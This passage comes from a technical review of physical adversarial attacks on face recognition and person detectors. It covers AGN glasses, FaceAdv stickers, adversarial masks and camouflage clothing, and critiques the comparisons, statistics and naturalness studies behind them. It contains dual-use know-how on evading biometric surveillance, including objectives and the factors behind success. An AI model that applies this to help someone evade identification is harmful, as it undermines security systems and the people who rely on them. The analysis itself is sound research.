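This test did not include the 2016 method, which was not designed for changing light and had performed poorly in informal trials.

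The lighting test also gives a rough idea of how much a single result can vary. Each wearer had the same impersonation target as before, but new glasses and different conditions. B's success rate for one target on the ten-person OpenFace recogniser fell from 98% to 38%, while A's rate for another target rose from 65% to 100%. Across the 12 attacks, the rate moved up or down by an average of 22 percentage points, which is about as large as the AGNs' lead over the 2016 method for wearers A and B. Some of that change is due to the light and to the wearers holding still, so it is not a clean measure of chance.

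The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the frames from the printed tests to estimate how head angle changed the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For the VGG recognisers, each degree away from facing the camera, either up and down or from side to side, multiplied the odds by 0.94. Ten degrees would multiply them by about 0.54. An attack that works in 90% of frames would then work in about 83%, and one that works in half would work in about 35%.

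For the OpenFace recognisers, tilting the head up or down made the attack more successful. Each degree multiplied the odds of success by 1.12, so ten degrees roughly tripled them. The 2018 analysis, which did not separate the two kinds of network, found that tilting helped the attack overall, and Sharif and colleagues advised operators to mount cameras at face level. The later model suggests that this advice suits OpenFace but would help the attacker against VGG. Neither analysis covers large angles. Light level had no significant effect in the later one.

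### What else could explain the gap

The paper describes the pose model as part of training the generators, and does not say whether the rerun of the 2016 method also used it. It says the older method was not designed for changing light, which suggests that the researchers ran it in its original form. If so, the older method accounted for head turns only through small random shifts and rotations, while the AGNs had trained on the actual perspective. C's drop from 88% to 40% shows that leaving out a model of the physical conditions can greatly weaken the attack, even with a generator. Nobody has reported a test that leaves out the pose model.

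The AGNs also had more chances, because the researchers printed the best of 48 generated designs for each attack. There is no mention of a similar selection for the 2016 method. In one sense this is an advantage of a generator, since running direct optimisation 48 times on the 2016 laptop would have taken nearly nine days. But the benefit then comes from having more candidates, which someone with a faster computer could also produce by direct optimisation.

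The 2018 version describes a more lenient procedure, in which Sharif and colleagues kept the best 12 of the 48 designs, then printed and tested designs from that set by hand until one worked. The 2019 paper mentions only the best design, yet 21 of its 24 AGN success rates for the first printed test are identical to those of 2018. This may be because the pair printed in those 21 cases was also the one that had scored best digitally, and the researchers redid only the other three. If not, some of the published rates may come from glasses that had already passed a printed test.

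For impersonation, the choice of target matters even more. When an AGN failed to impersonate somebody, the researchers picked another target at random and tried again, up to a limit of four targets. They went through 22 targets to get 12 impersonations, only four of which worked with the first target. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average success rate drops from 68% to 37%. Their true rates were probably close to zero, since the researchers listed even an attack that worked in 3% of frames as a success.

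The table gives the older method's rates only for targets on which the AGNs eventually succeeded. Those people may have been easy to impersonate by any method, which would raise both methods' rates. But the procedure excluded targets on which the AGNs failed and kept those on which the older method failed, so the 68% and the 31% are not comparable. A fair comparison would also need the older method's results on the ten abandoned targets.

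A generator could still plausibly help with colour. The AGNs learned from pictures in printable colours, whereas the 2016 method had only its weak non-printability score. In the regression, going from the most to the least printable glasses multiplied the odds of success by 0.34, which would reduce a 90% success rate to about 75%. Sharif and colleagues argue that AGNs capture the requirements of printing better than the explicit penalties do. They may well be right about those particular penalties, but extreme colours were also the main reason they had to abandon targets when using AGNs, so learning from printable pictures did not solve the problem. Direct optimisation could also use the measured colour range, by moving each pixel back into it after every step.

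The printed dodging test gives little reason to think that a generator helps people in general. The methods were nearly equal for two wearers, and the very large difference for the third is unexplained. For impersonation, the complete AGN procedure is probably better than the complete 2016 procedure, but we can't determine from the data how much of the improvement comes from the generator and how much from the pose model, the extra designs and the choice of targets.

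### FaceAdv and its comparison with AGNs

*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested AGNs again, as the baseline for a new method called FaceAdv. FaceAdv makes three small paper stickers for areas of the face such as the brow ridges, the bridge of the nose and the folds beside the mouth.

FaceAdv also trains a generator against a discriminator and a fixed recogniser, but the discriminator has a much smaller job. For each sticker, the generator produces a square of colour and a black-and-white mask, and the program cuts the square to the shape of the mask. The discriminator receives only the mask and compares it with a collection of 15,000 circles, squares, pentagons, hexagons and heptagons. It keeps the stickers easy to cut out and has no influence on the colours. The generator's loss is

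$$\mathcal{L}_{G} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}$$

where the first term comes from the discriminator, the second measures how far the recogniser is from the desired error, and the third is the total variation of the colours. The weights are $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 1$. As far as colour is concerned, then, FaceAdv resembles the 2016 method, with a smoothness penalty and no examples to imitate.

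Shen and colleagues tried to give the stickers a recognisable design by training on images of cartoon characters and national flags. Every attempt failed, which they attributed to a conflict between making the stickers resemble the training images and making them fool the recogniser. This is some evidence against the idea that a discriminator makes an attack stronger.

Much of their effort went into modeling how the stickers would look on a real face. The program reconstructs the wearer's face in 3D from a photograph, bends the stickers over it and shades them to match the light. It also varies their size by up to 10% and their angle by up to 10 degrees, because people can't place paper stickers on their own noses exactly.

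In the main comparison, ten student volunteers acted as attackers against three recognisers stronger than those of 2019. They faced the camera from 50 centimetres away in normal indoor light. The table shows the success rates.

| Recogniser | Test | Dodging, FaceAdv | Dodging, AGN | Impersonation, FaceAdv | Impersonation, AGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Digital | 84.0% | 86.5% | 63.2% | 14.8% |
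| CosFace | Digital | 100% | 99.5% | 88.7% | 70.8% |
| FaceNet | Digital | 100% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 25.7% |
| ArcFace | Worn | 75.0% | 50.0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| CosFace | Worn | 100% | 50.0% | 29.2% | 0% |
| FaceNet | Worn | 100% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 0% |

Shen and colleagues summarise the physical results as an improvement of about 50% for both kinds of attack. The average gains in their figures are smaller, about 38 percentage points for dodging and 29 for impersonation.

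The number of trials behind the worn results is also uncertain. The paper describes ten wearers with about 110 video frames each, but every worn rate in the table is a multiple of 1/24, and every worn dodging rate is a multiple of 1/8. Eight wearers and three targets would produce these rates if each attack counted as a single success or failure. In that case, the 50% dodging rate for an AGN against CosFace means that four of eight people dodged it.

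### Was the comparison fair?

Shen and colleagues were careful in some respects. They had the volunteers look straight ahead because an AGN's green markers must stay visible, and they used the same balance between realism and misclassification as the original AGN paper. They also checked their reproduction on VGGFace, the type of network on which the original had worked.

In that check, three people wearing AGN glasses dodged recognition every time but impersonated their targets in only 11.2% of cases. The researchers call this similar to the original results. Impersonation averaged 40% on the original 143-person VGG recogniser, but each wearer had tried two targets, and the average falls to 20% if the abandoned targets count as zero. The 2020 researchers used three targets per wearer and don't mention replacing any. The difference between the two studies may therefore be due as much to how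 they counted targets as to the quality of the reproduction.

A bigger problem is that FaceAdv and the AGNs put their patterns in different places. Shen and colleagues tried all ten combinations of three positions out of five and used the best one for each recogniser, whereas the position of glasses is fixed. Size matters too, since digital impersonation success against ArcFace rose from 16.9% to 56.7% when they enlarged the side of each sticker from 80 to 100 pixels. They attribute the AGNs' failure partly to the small area of the frames and partly to the newer recognisers having learned from far more faces. Wei and colleagues also cite the limited area of eyeglasses as the reason for moving to larger patches and stickers.

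Since both methods use a generator, the comparison can't show whether a generator helps. When people wore the AGN glasses, at least as reproduced here, impersonation never succeeded against three good recognisers of 2020, and dodging worked about half the time. The digital dodging rates were nearly equal (95% for FaceAdv and 93% for the AGNs, on average), so the difference in dodging appeared only once the patterns were printed and worn. This is consistent with FaceAdv having a better physical model, a better position on the face, or both.

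FaceAdv's stickers dodged ArcFace in only 37.5% of cases at 70 centimetres, half the rate at 50 centimetres. The impersonation success rate against ArcFace rose from 4.2% to 29.2% when wearers turned their heads so that the stickers faced the camera more fully, and fell to zero when they turned the other way.

### An experiment that would settle it

A controlled experiment would change only how the program searches for a pattern, and keep the frames, photographs, printer, and models of pose and light the same. Comparing four search methods would be enough to distinguish the main explanations.

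| Version | What the program adjusts | Limits on the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixels | The 2016 penalties |
| 2 | Pixels | The printer's measured colour range |
| 3 | A pretrained generator's weights | The printer's measured colour range |
| 4 | A pretrained generator's weights | The measured colour range and a discriminator |

A gap in effectiveness between versions 1 and 2 would be due to the treatment of colour, between 2 and 3 to the generator, and between 3 and 4 to the discriminator. All four versions should use the same misclassification loss and choose from the same number of candidate designs. The researchers would have to fix the targets in advance and count every failure. Each wearer should also be tested in ordinary frames, in case those alone cause recognition errors.

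The number of wearers matters more than the number of video frames. In the 2019 data, the AGNs' lead in impersonation had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points across the three wearers. If that is typical, an experiment would need about 18 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. This estimate is very rough because it is based on three people, but it suggests that three were too few.

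Some recent studies use parts of this design. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their face paint on 20 people, which is the right scale, but its simple patterns don't require a generator trained on real designs. The 2025 near-infrared study, *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, compares its patches with Cohen and Sharif's earlier attack, both digitally and on volunteers. Like the comparison of FaceAdv with the AGNs, it compares two complete attacks.

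Kaznacheev and colleagues show that a printed attack can work without a generator. Their program starts with a blank patch and adds soft blobs one at a time, keeping those that improve the attack. It needs only the recogniser's outputs, not its gradients. They report that the patch works well on people in front of a camera. A generator might still have done better.

An experiment with four versions and 18 wearers requires a lot of printing. Simulation could help to choose which designs to print, but it could not replace the wearers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' simulations were too optimistic, though they mostly ranked the patterns and recognisers correctly. With glasses, however, the 2019 digital test found the two methods about equal, while the printed test found a difference.

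## Do the generated glasses look real to people?

For their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues tested whether people would take AGN designs for real glasses. They recruited 301 participants in the United States, aged 18 to 73, through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers told participants that they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant looked at 30 pairs of glasses in random order, 15 with real designs and 15 with adversarial ones, and labelled each pair as real or generated by an algorithm.

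The real designs came from the pictures used to pretrain the generator. The adversarial ones came from AGNs, from the 2016 method, or from a version of the 2016 method that capped how far each colour value could change. All the glasses had the same shape and differed only in colouring. In the table, "for printing" refers to patterns computed for the printed tests, though participants saw these on a screen, like the others.

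| Designs | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real | 61% |
| AGN, all kinds | 47% |
| AGN, digital | 49% |
| AGN, for printing | 45% |
| 2016 method, digital | 31% |
| 2016 method, digital, with a cap | 30% |
| 2016 method, for printing | 34% |

Participants labelled well under 100% of the real designs as real, partly because none of the pictures looked like photographs and they knew that an algorithm had made some of the patterns. The difference between the rows is therefore what matters. Someone who labelled one real design and one AGN design would have been right about 57% of the time on average (the mean of 61% and 53%), compared with 50% for guessing. With a digital pattern from the 2016 method in place of the AGN design, the figure is about 65%. These figures are rough because participants were more doubtful of the real designs when the adversarial ones were convincing.

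### How to read the odds ratios

Sharif and colleagues express the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a design being marked real are the share of "real" labels divided by the share of "generated" labels. For real designs against all AGN designs, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.61/0.39}{0.47/0.53} \approx \frac{1.564}{0.887} \approx 1.76$$

The published figure is 1.71 because the researchers calculated it before rounding the percentages. For example, 60.6% and 47.4% round to the same whole numbers and give 1.71.

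The paper interprets this odds ratio to mean that real designs were 1.71 times as likely to be marked real. That overstates the difference, since the shares marked real were 61% and 47%, a ratio of only 1.3. Similarly, the odds ratio between digital AGN designs and those of the 2016 method is 2.19, but the share marked real is about 1.6 times as large for the AGN designs.

The significance tests treat all 9,030 labels as independent, although each participant supplied 30 of them and some people label nearly everything as fake. The true p-values are therefore probably larger than the published ones, but this is unlikely to matter for a gap as wide as 49% versus 31%.

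The digital version of the 2016 method ran without its penalties for roughness and unprintable colours, which is a better reason to doubt that gap. The patterns for printing needed both penalties, so they make a fairer comparison, and there the AGN led by 11 percentage points instead of 18. The penalties seem to have done little for realism, as the 2016 method scored 34% with them and 31% without.

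### Each added demand makes the glasses look less real

The AGN designs became less convincing as they had to meet more requirements. When the glasses also had to fool a detector, a second network trained to spot attacks, the share marked real fell from 49% to 43%. Digital designs that let one person dodge recognition were marked real 52% of the time, but designs meant to work for many people scored 38%, only four points above the 2016 method's patterns for printing. Impersonation also seems to have made the designs less convincing. Digital designs scored 49% overall and those for dodging 52%, so those for impersonation must have scored less, about 46% if the two kinds were equally common.

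Part of the explanation is that each new demand rules out some patterns. Let $A$ be the set of patterns that fool the recogniser, $B$ the set that fool the detector, and $r(p)$ the share of people who take pattern $p$ for real. Then

$$\max_{p \in A \cap B} r(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in A} r(p)$$

The most realistic pattern that fools both the recogniser and the detector cannot look more real than the most realistic pattern that only has to fool the recogniser. The two could look equally real if the second pattern also fooled the detector.

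The inequality applies to the best pattern, whereas the study measured averages. The averages probably fell because training starts from ordinary glasses, gives misclassification more weight than realism ($\kappa = 0.25$) and stops as soon as the designs succeed. Harder attacks need more updates, and each update can move the designs further from ordinary glasses. With a large number of wearers, the patterns no longer resembled real eyeglasses, and the researchers had to train separate generators for groups of similar faces. Plotting realism against the number of updates would test this explanation.

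### Why a cap on colour changes did not help

Capping how far each pixel could move from a plain colour did not make the glasses look more ordinary, as the capped patterns scored 30%, no better than the uncapped ones. The cap was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 120 of 255 intensity levels. Sharif and colleagues chose it as the lowest cap that kept success rates close to those of the uncapped attack.

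A cap of this size allows large colour changes. On a mid-grey frame, a colour channel that starts at 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97. Neighbouring pixels can therefore differ by as much as 0.94, so the cap does not prevent loud blotches. The much weaker projected gradient descent attack had a tighter cap of 0.12, which should keep frames closer to a plain colour. Participants did not rate those patterns, so it is unclear whether even they would have passed for real.

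### A convincing minority

Some AGN designs were much more convincing than the average. Participants marked half of the real designs as real at least 60% of the time. They did the same for 26% of the digital AGN designs and 14% of those for printing. If AGN designs had been indistinguishable from real ones, about half of them would have reached 60%.

Some of these designs may have scored well by chance. A design that people take for real 49% of the time on average would have about a 22% chance of scoring 60% or more with 20 judges, and about a 2% chance with 100. The researchers could remove this effect by using one group of participants to pick the best designs and another to score them.

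Sharif and colleagues chose each printed design from 48 for its strength, regardless of appearance. A wearer needs only one convincing pair, and another of the 48 might have looked more ordinary and still worked, so the 45% for printed attacks may understate how real an AGN's glasses can look. Having people rate all 48 would show how much strength a user gives up by choosing the most ordinary-looking one.

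### A picture of a frame is not a person wearing glasses

Someone standing next to the wearer of the printed glasses could notice the shine or edges of the glossy paper, or that the glasses looked odd on that particular face. Participants in the study saw only flat pictures and couldn't notice any of this, which may have made the study too lenient. But the mention of an algorithm may also have made it too strict, because participants were looking for fakes, which a bystander has little reason to do.

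The researchers had also adapted the real designs to a single frame shape and to printable colours. The study therefore tested whether a pattern resembled the AGN's training pictures, which is also what the discriminator checks. Comparing the patterns with photographs of glasses from a shop would have been a harder test.

Glasses that look real can still attract attention. Most people would accept that a pair of pink and green designer frames is real, and would still remember who wore them. Shen and colleagues raise this objection to the AGN glasses, saying that colourful frames look unusual because most people wear frames in a solid colour. The user study can't resolve this objection, because its real designs included patterned ones and nobody asked participants whether a pair would attract their attention.

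Shen and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need to be inconspicuous, because nobody is watching when a face unlocks a phone or a car, pays in an unstaffed shop or opens the door of an automated building. Sharif and colleagues likewise distinguish unlocking a phone from passing an airport checkpoint where human operators monitor the system. The AGN's advantage in realism therefore matters only where somebody is watching and would not find patterned frames odd. If nobody is watching, the attacker might as well choose the strongest pattern.

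### Natural-looking patches against person detectors

Many later measurements of the trade-off concern patches on clothing that hide the wearer from a person detector, a network that finds people in a picture without identifying them. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, made such patches with a diffusion model. They showed 114 people examples of what they meant by natural, then asked them to label patches as natural or unnatural.

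| Patch | Judged natural |
|---|---|
| Earlier patch with no requirement to look natural | 2.63% |
| Earlier patch from a GAN | 14.03% |
| Patch from the diffusion model | 69.29% |
| Real images | 99.99% |

The researchers also tested nine detectors on images of people wearing a patch and measured how much of their usual accuracy the detectors kept. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Patches can be compared fairly only if they were computed on the same detector. In one such pair, the detectors kept an average of 37% of their accuracy with the GAN patch and 38% with the diffusion patch, so the diffusion model made patches look far more natural with almost no loss of strength. In another pair, they kept 20% with the patch that did not have to look natural and 41% with the diffusion patch. A better generator can therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the strength lost by making a patch look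 natural.

Making a patch look natural sometimes weakens the attack very little. Lin and colleagues normally gave the diffusion model a text prompt, such as "dog", throughout the attack. When they used the prompt only for the starting image, the patch lost its natural look, but the detector's remaining accuracy hardly changed (8.2% instead of 8.5%).

Scores from different studies cannot be ranked against each other. In this study, 14% of labels for one GAN method were "natural", but the same method scored 47.75% in *AdvART* (2023), where 20 participants took part and the paper's own patch scored 94.45%. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated patches from 1 to 7, and the researchers' own patches again had the best average rating. Researchers who choose which of their own and older patches to show have an advantage unrelated to their method.

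*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) compares joint training, as in an AGN, with latent search. The patches showed flowers and were meant to hide nearby objects from a detector. The detector's precision at finding people was 80.3% with no patch and 28.4% with a patch that did not have to look natural. With the same type of small generator, it was 46.0% for joint training and 41.2% for latent search. Searching within BigGAN, a larger generator, lowered it to 32.0% at best, and the researchers thought the BigGAN patches looked the most natural.

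The researchers describe a clear trade-off between a patch's appearance and its strength. The average over all kinds of object hardly supports this, since a plain black square reduced it from 43.8% to 4.2% and the other patches left it between 3.4% and 4.4%. The figures for people fit better, because no generated patch was as strong as the unrestricted one. The search through latent space also drifted away from realistic images. In long runs the flowers turned completely black, until the researchers randomly varied the patch's brightness and contrast during the search.

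*BadPatch*, which describes T-shirt patches made by Wang and colleagues, gives the clearest measurement of the trade-off within a single method. They ran their optimisation a second time on the finished patch for each of four detectors. Success rose by about 3 percentage points on average, while the patch's similarity to a written description of the original picture fell by nearly 10. A neural network measured that similarity, though, and people may not have minded the change as much.

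### Choosing a pattern that is irregular anyway

A pattern can also be made to look natural without a generator. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) restricts the pattern to camouflage, made of irregular patches in a few colours, and optimises where the patches go. In a survey, 93 people rated pictures of eight T-shirts with the same cut on a scale from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The camouflage averaged 4.89, compared with 6.08 and 5.05 for two ordinary textures, and scored significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns.

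In simulation, the camouflage was also stronger than the GAN patch. By the usual criterion for a detection, it hid the wearer in 99.5% of cases, compared with 67.4% for the patch. Restricting the pattern therefore does not have to weaken it, at least when it covers a whole garment. But putting more weight on fooling the detector increased success and made the pattern look less like camouflage. Later designs of this kind have become stronger. The clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) hid its wearers more than 90% of the time from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

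*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) applies a similar idea to traffic signs by imitating natural damage. When 32 people rated the signs for realism, the damaged signs scored close to real ones. Both methods imitate something people expect to be irregular, so an unusual arrangement of blotches or scratches doesn't stand out much. The nearest equivalent for eyeglasses is probably tortoiseshell, which varies from pair to pair. But frames have much less room than a shirt for a pattern that looks ordinary and still fools face recognition.

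An attack can also avoid notice by being very faint. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered and unaltered pictures. They picked out the altered one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an earlier method. But these were digital images, and such faint changes would probably not survive printing.

### Measuring naturalness

Papers on physical attacks often claim that their attacks look natural without testing it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 such papers. Twenty stressed that their attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had asked people.

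Li and colleagues then built a benchmark from 2,688 pictures of cars in a driving simulator. Some cars were plain or had harmless paintwork, and others carried one of five published attacks. Each of 126 participants looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then rated how natural it looked from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the highest-rated attack averaged 2.77. The other attacks scored lower, including two that their inventors had presented as especially natural.

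In the study of cars, distance, angle and light changed the naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%, and the attacks looked more natural from further away. The ranking of the attacks also depended on these conditions. One attack was more natural than another overall, but less natural at ten metres and from certain angles. The lead that AGN glasses had in flat, front-facing pictures might therefore grow, shrink or disappear across a room, but it isn't possible to infer which from a study of cars.

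Asking people is slow, so some researchers use a formula or a model instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against robots, measures the jump in colour at the edge of a patch and the total variation inside it. In *MAGIC* (2024), a language model scores each patch for naturalness, and the patch passes if its score is high enough.

These substitutes are useful only if they match people's judgements, which can be uneven. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tests generative models on two examples of this. People find a face grotesque if its eyes and mouth are flipped upside down, but they hardly notice the change if the whole picture is then turned upside down. They can also overlook physically impossible shadows and reflections. A discriminator might penalise flaws that people would not notice and miss obvious ones. According to the survey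 *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), user studies will probably remain crucial because formulas do not fully capture what people perceive.

### A test with worn glasses

To find out whether AGN glasses go unnoticed, researchers would have to put them on people and not tell the observers what the study was about. A participant could sit at a reception desk and compare visitors with the photographs on their identity cards, believing that this was the task under study. The visitors would wear one of five kinds of glasses:

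- plain frames from a shop
- patterned frames from a shop
- real patterned designs, printed on paper and attached to a 3D-printed frame
- AGN designs, printed and attached in the same way
- designs from direct optimisation, also printed and attached in the same way

After the visitor left, the researcher would ask the participant to describe the visitor, then ask whether anything had looked odd, and only then mention the glasses. These questions reveal the study's purpose, so each participant could judge only one visitor. *AuraMask* (2026), a study of photo filters against face recognition, used a similar design to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. In each of two rounds, 315 participants each judged one of seven filters.

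A camera at the desk would run the recogniser at the same time, so the study would measure both how well each pair fooled the recogniser and how real it looked. The distance and lighting should vary, because they mattered so much for the cars. If 10% of observers noticed the real patterned designs and 25% noticed the AGN designs, the study would need about 100 observers for each kind of glasses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need several wearers and several designs of each kind, so that one ugly pair couldn't skew the result.

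The most informative test would compare AGN designs with real designs printed the same way, since only the pattern differs. If observers noticed both equally often, the generator would have succeeded at imitating real glasses. If they also noticed patterned frames from a shop much more often than plain ones, Shen and colleagues would be right that such glasses attract attention however real they look.

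## Do the patterns work for other wearers and on other recognisers?

In the 2016 and 2019 tests with printed glasses, each pair was designed for one wearer and one recogniser. An attacker could compute a pattern once for many people if it also worked for other wearers, and would not need access to the target system if it also worked on other recognisers.

### Ten pairs of glasses for 43 strangers

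Sharif and colleagues made universal glasses in 2019 by training an AGN on photographs of many people at once. The misclassification term sums over everyone in the set, so training favours designs that work for several faces. To keep the designs looking ordinary, they sorted sets of 50 or 100 people into clusters of ten with similar feature vectors and trained a separate generator on each cluster. They expected an ordinary-looking design to be easier to find for ten similar people than for ten very different ones.

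The tests were digital and used the 143-person VGG and OpenFace recognisers, with one photograph of each person for training and another for testing. Both recognisers had identified the chosen photographs with high confidence, which makes dodging harder. A generator trained on 100 randomly chosen people produced 100 designs, and a search then picked the ten that together worked for the most people. On average over five random choices of the 100 people, those ten pairs let 92% of the remaining 43 dodge VGG and 94% dodge OpenFace. Training on five people and using five pairs let more than half of the others dodge recognition.

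These figures count the best of ten pairs for each person. The share of people who can dodge with a set $S$ of ten pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\;\max_{g \in S}\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x_p + g) \neq p\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $x_p$ is the test photograph of person $p$, and $F$ gives the name that the recogniser returns for the photograph with glasses $g$. The bracket counts as 1 if that name is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because of the maximum, one working pair out of ten is enough. If each pair worked for only 22% of people, independently of the others, ten pairs would still cover $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or about 92%.

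Sharif and colleagues found that success depended mainly on how many people the generator had trained on, and less on the number of pairs, so the result is not mostly due to having ten tries. Ten ordinary pairs might still let a fair number of people dodge the 143-person OpenFace network, because the ordinary glasses tested as a baseline fooled it 22% of the time, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence.

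The researchers picked the ten pairs on the same test photographs they used for scoring, which makes the result look better than it would be in use. Testing on a third photograph of each person would have shown how much this matters. A wearer without access to the recogniser also has to guess which pair to put on. With access, the wearer can test all ten, but could also compute a personal pair. Nobody wore the universal glasses, because a physical test would have needed far more people than the three available.

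### One mask for everyone

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, looked for a single pattern that works for everybody. They printed it on a fabric face mask of the kind people wore during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method is direct optimisation, starting from a white mask, with the objective

$$\min_{M}\; \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\cos\bigl(f_j(x \oplus M),\, e_j\bigr)+1}{2}\right] + 0.1\; TV(M)$$

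Here $M$ is the pattern and $x \oplus M$ is a photograph with the mask fitted to the face in 3D. The set $J$ contains one or more recognisers, and $e_j$ is the feature vector that recogniser $j$ computes for the same person without the mask. The average runs over photographs of different people and over random changes in the mask's position, brightness and contrast. Apart from the 3D fitting, the main change from the 2016 method is that the photographs show 100 people instead of one.

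The researchers trained the pattern on 500 photographs and tested it digitally on 200 other people. On ArcFace, it lowered the average similarity to a person's own reference from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks computed for each person lowered it by only about 0.1 more. A pattern computed only on men worked just as well on women, with an average similarity of 0.097, and one computed only on women lowered the average for men to 0.145.

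For the physical test, 30 volunteers walked along a corridor past a surveillance camera, once in each kind of mask. The system reported a match when it recognised a person in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 in the adversarial fabric mask and at least 25 of the 30 in every comparison mask. It recognised people in 74.83% of frames without a mask, 53.04% with a plain blue mask and 5.72% with the adversarial one. This was a white-box test, run on the recogniser the researchers used to compute the pattern.

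The mask result can't be compared with the 92% for glasses, because a mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, and even a plain one causes many recognition failures. But it shows that a universal pattern doesn't require a generator. It is also stronger evidence about real wearers, because it tested ten times as many people as the 2019 printed test and used one pattern for all of them.

The optimised masks looked like the lower half of a man's face, even when all the training photographs showed women. Zolfi and colleagues suspect that a bias in the recognisers is the cause. Masks printed with an ordinary male or female face also hid people better than plain ones, and their wearers were recognised in about 30% of frames. Facial features therefore seem useful in an attack, and direct optimisation can find them without a face generator.

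### From one recogniser to another

To test transfer, Sharif and colleagues checked whether AGN glasses that dodged one recogniser also dodged another with a different architecture. The last column of the table shows how often ordinary glasses fool the second recogniser.

| Computed on | Tested on | Digital | Printed and worn | Ordinary glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63.33% | 43.84% | 14% |
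| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88.33% | 51.78% | 22% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10.00% | 27.77% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 11.67% | 19.86% | 5% |

The digital test had 30 attempts for each small recogniser and 60 for each large one, so the 10% is three successes. The figures for the printed glasses count only frames in which the glasses had already fooled the first recogniser, and they come from the same three wearers.

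Glasses computed on VGG often fooled OpenFace, but the reverse was rare. OpenFace is the weaker network and therefore easier to fool. It has 3.74 million parameters, compared with about 268 million for VGG, and scores 92.92% on a standard benchmark of face pairs, compared with 98.95%. An attacker who relies on transfer will probably compute the pattern on a public research model and use it against a better recogniser. The relevant success rates for that attacker are the 10% and 12% for glasses computed on OpenFace and tried on VGG, which are only about seven percentage points above the rates for ordinary glasses.

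Attacks with universal glasses also transferred better from VGG to OpenFace than in the other direction. With ten pairs from generators trained on 100 people, the rates were 82% and 26%. Patterns that work on many faces may depend less on features specific to one network, which would explain why the 26% is higher than the 12% for glasses made for a single wearer.

These tests covered only dodging and did not include the 2016 method, so they don't show whether a generator helps with transfer. Zolfi and colleagues found good transfer with direct optimisation alone. A mask computed on a 100-layer ArcFace network lowered average similarity to 0.168 on a 50-layer version and 0.282 on an 18-layer one. A mask computed on MagFace, which differs from ArcFace in its training loss, lowered it to 0.065 on MagFace itself and 0.255 on ArcFace. However, all of these recognisers use the same family of architectures,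 so they differ less from one another than OpenFace does from VGG.

### GenAP against direct optimisation

Xiao and colleagues designed GenAP, their search within a face generator, to transfer to other recognisers. From each of two collections, CelebA-HQ and the lower-quality LFW, they selected 400 pairs of photographs of the same person to test dodging and 400 pairs of different people to test impersonation. Using one recogniser as the substitute, they drew eyeglass frames onto one photograph in each pair and checked whether other recognisers then misclassified the pair.

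The table shows the results on CelebA-HQ for frames computed on ArcFace. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services. For impersonation, "direct" is the stronger version of direct optimisation, which starts from the target's face. "Pasted" means the researchers filled the frames with the corresponding part of the target's photograph, without optimisation.

| Tested on | Dodging, direct | Dodging, GenAP | Impersonation, pasted | Impersonation, direct | Impersonation, GenAP |
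|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 30% | 61% | 37% | 50% | 58% |
| FaceNet | 71% | 94% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Face++ | 16% | 80% | 24% | 25% | 34% |
| Aliyun | 74% | 99% | 9% | 8% | 17% |

With 400 pairs, the standard error of each rate for the research models is at most 2.5 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain GenAP's lead. The pattern was similar on LFW, where dodging CosFace succeeded in 49% of pairs with GenAP and 25% with direct optimisation.

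GenAP leads direct optimisation by 23 to 64 points for dodging, but by only 9 to 12 for impersonation. This may be partly because direct optimisation used a less effective setting in the dodging tests. According to the paper's appendix, it had no effective cap on colour changes in those tests, a setting that transferred less well in the impersonation tests. However, the main text implies that the cap of 40 levels applied to dodging too.

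Dodging also lacks a simple baseline like pasting. A natural one would fill the frames with part of a random stranger's face. GenAP starts from a random face, so comparing it with this baseline would show how much of its success comes from the search and how much from having somebody else's features around the eyes.

GenAP did not always outperform direct optimisation. With FaceNet as the substitute, it impersonated the target in 24.5% of pairs on CosFace and 27.5% on ArcFace, compared with 33% and 30% for direct optimisation. Pasting needs no substitute, so its success rates of 37% on CosFace and 47% on ArcFace are a fair comparison here too. Both methods fell short of those rates, so computing a pattern on a poor substitute can evidently be less effective than pasting.

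Transfer also worked better in one direction here. GenAP frames computed on ArcFace dodged FaceNet in 94% of pairs, but frames computed on FaceNet dodged ArcFace in only 36%.

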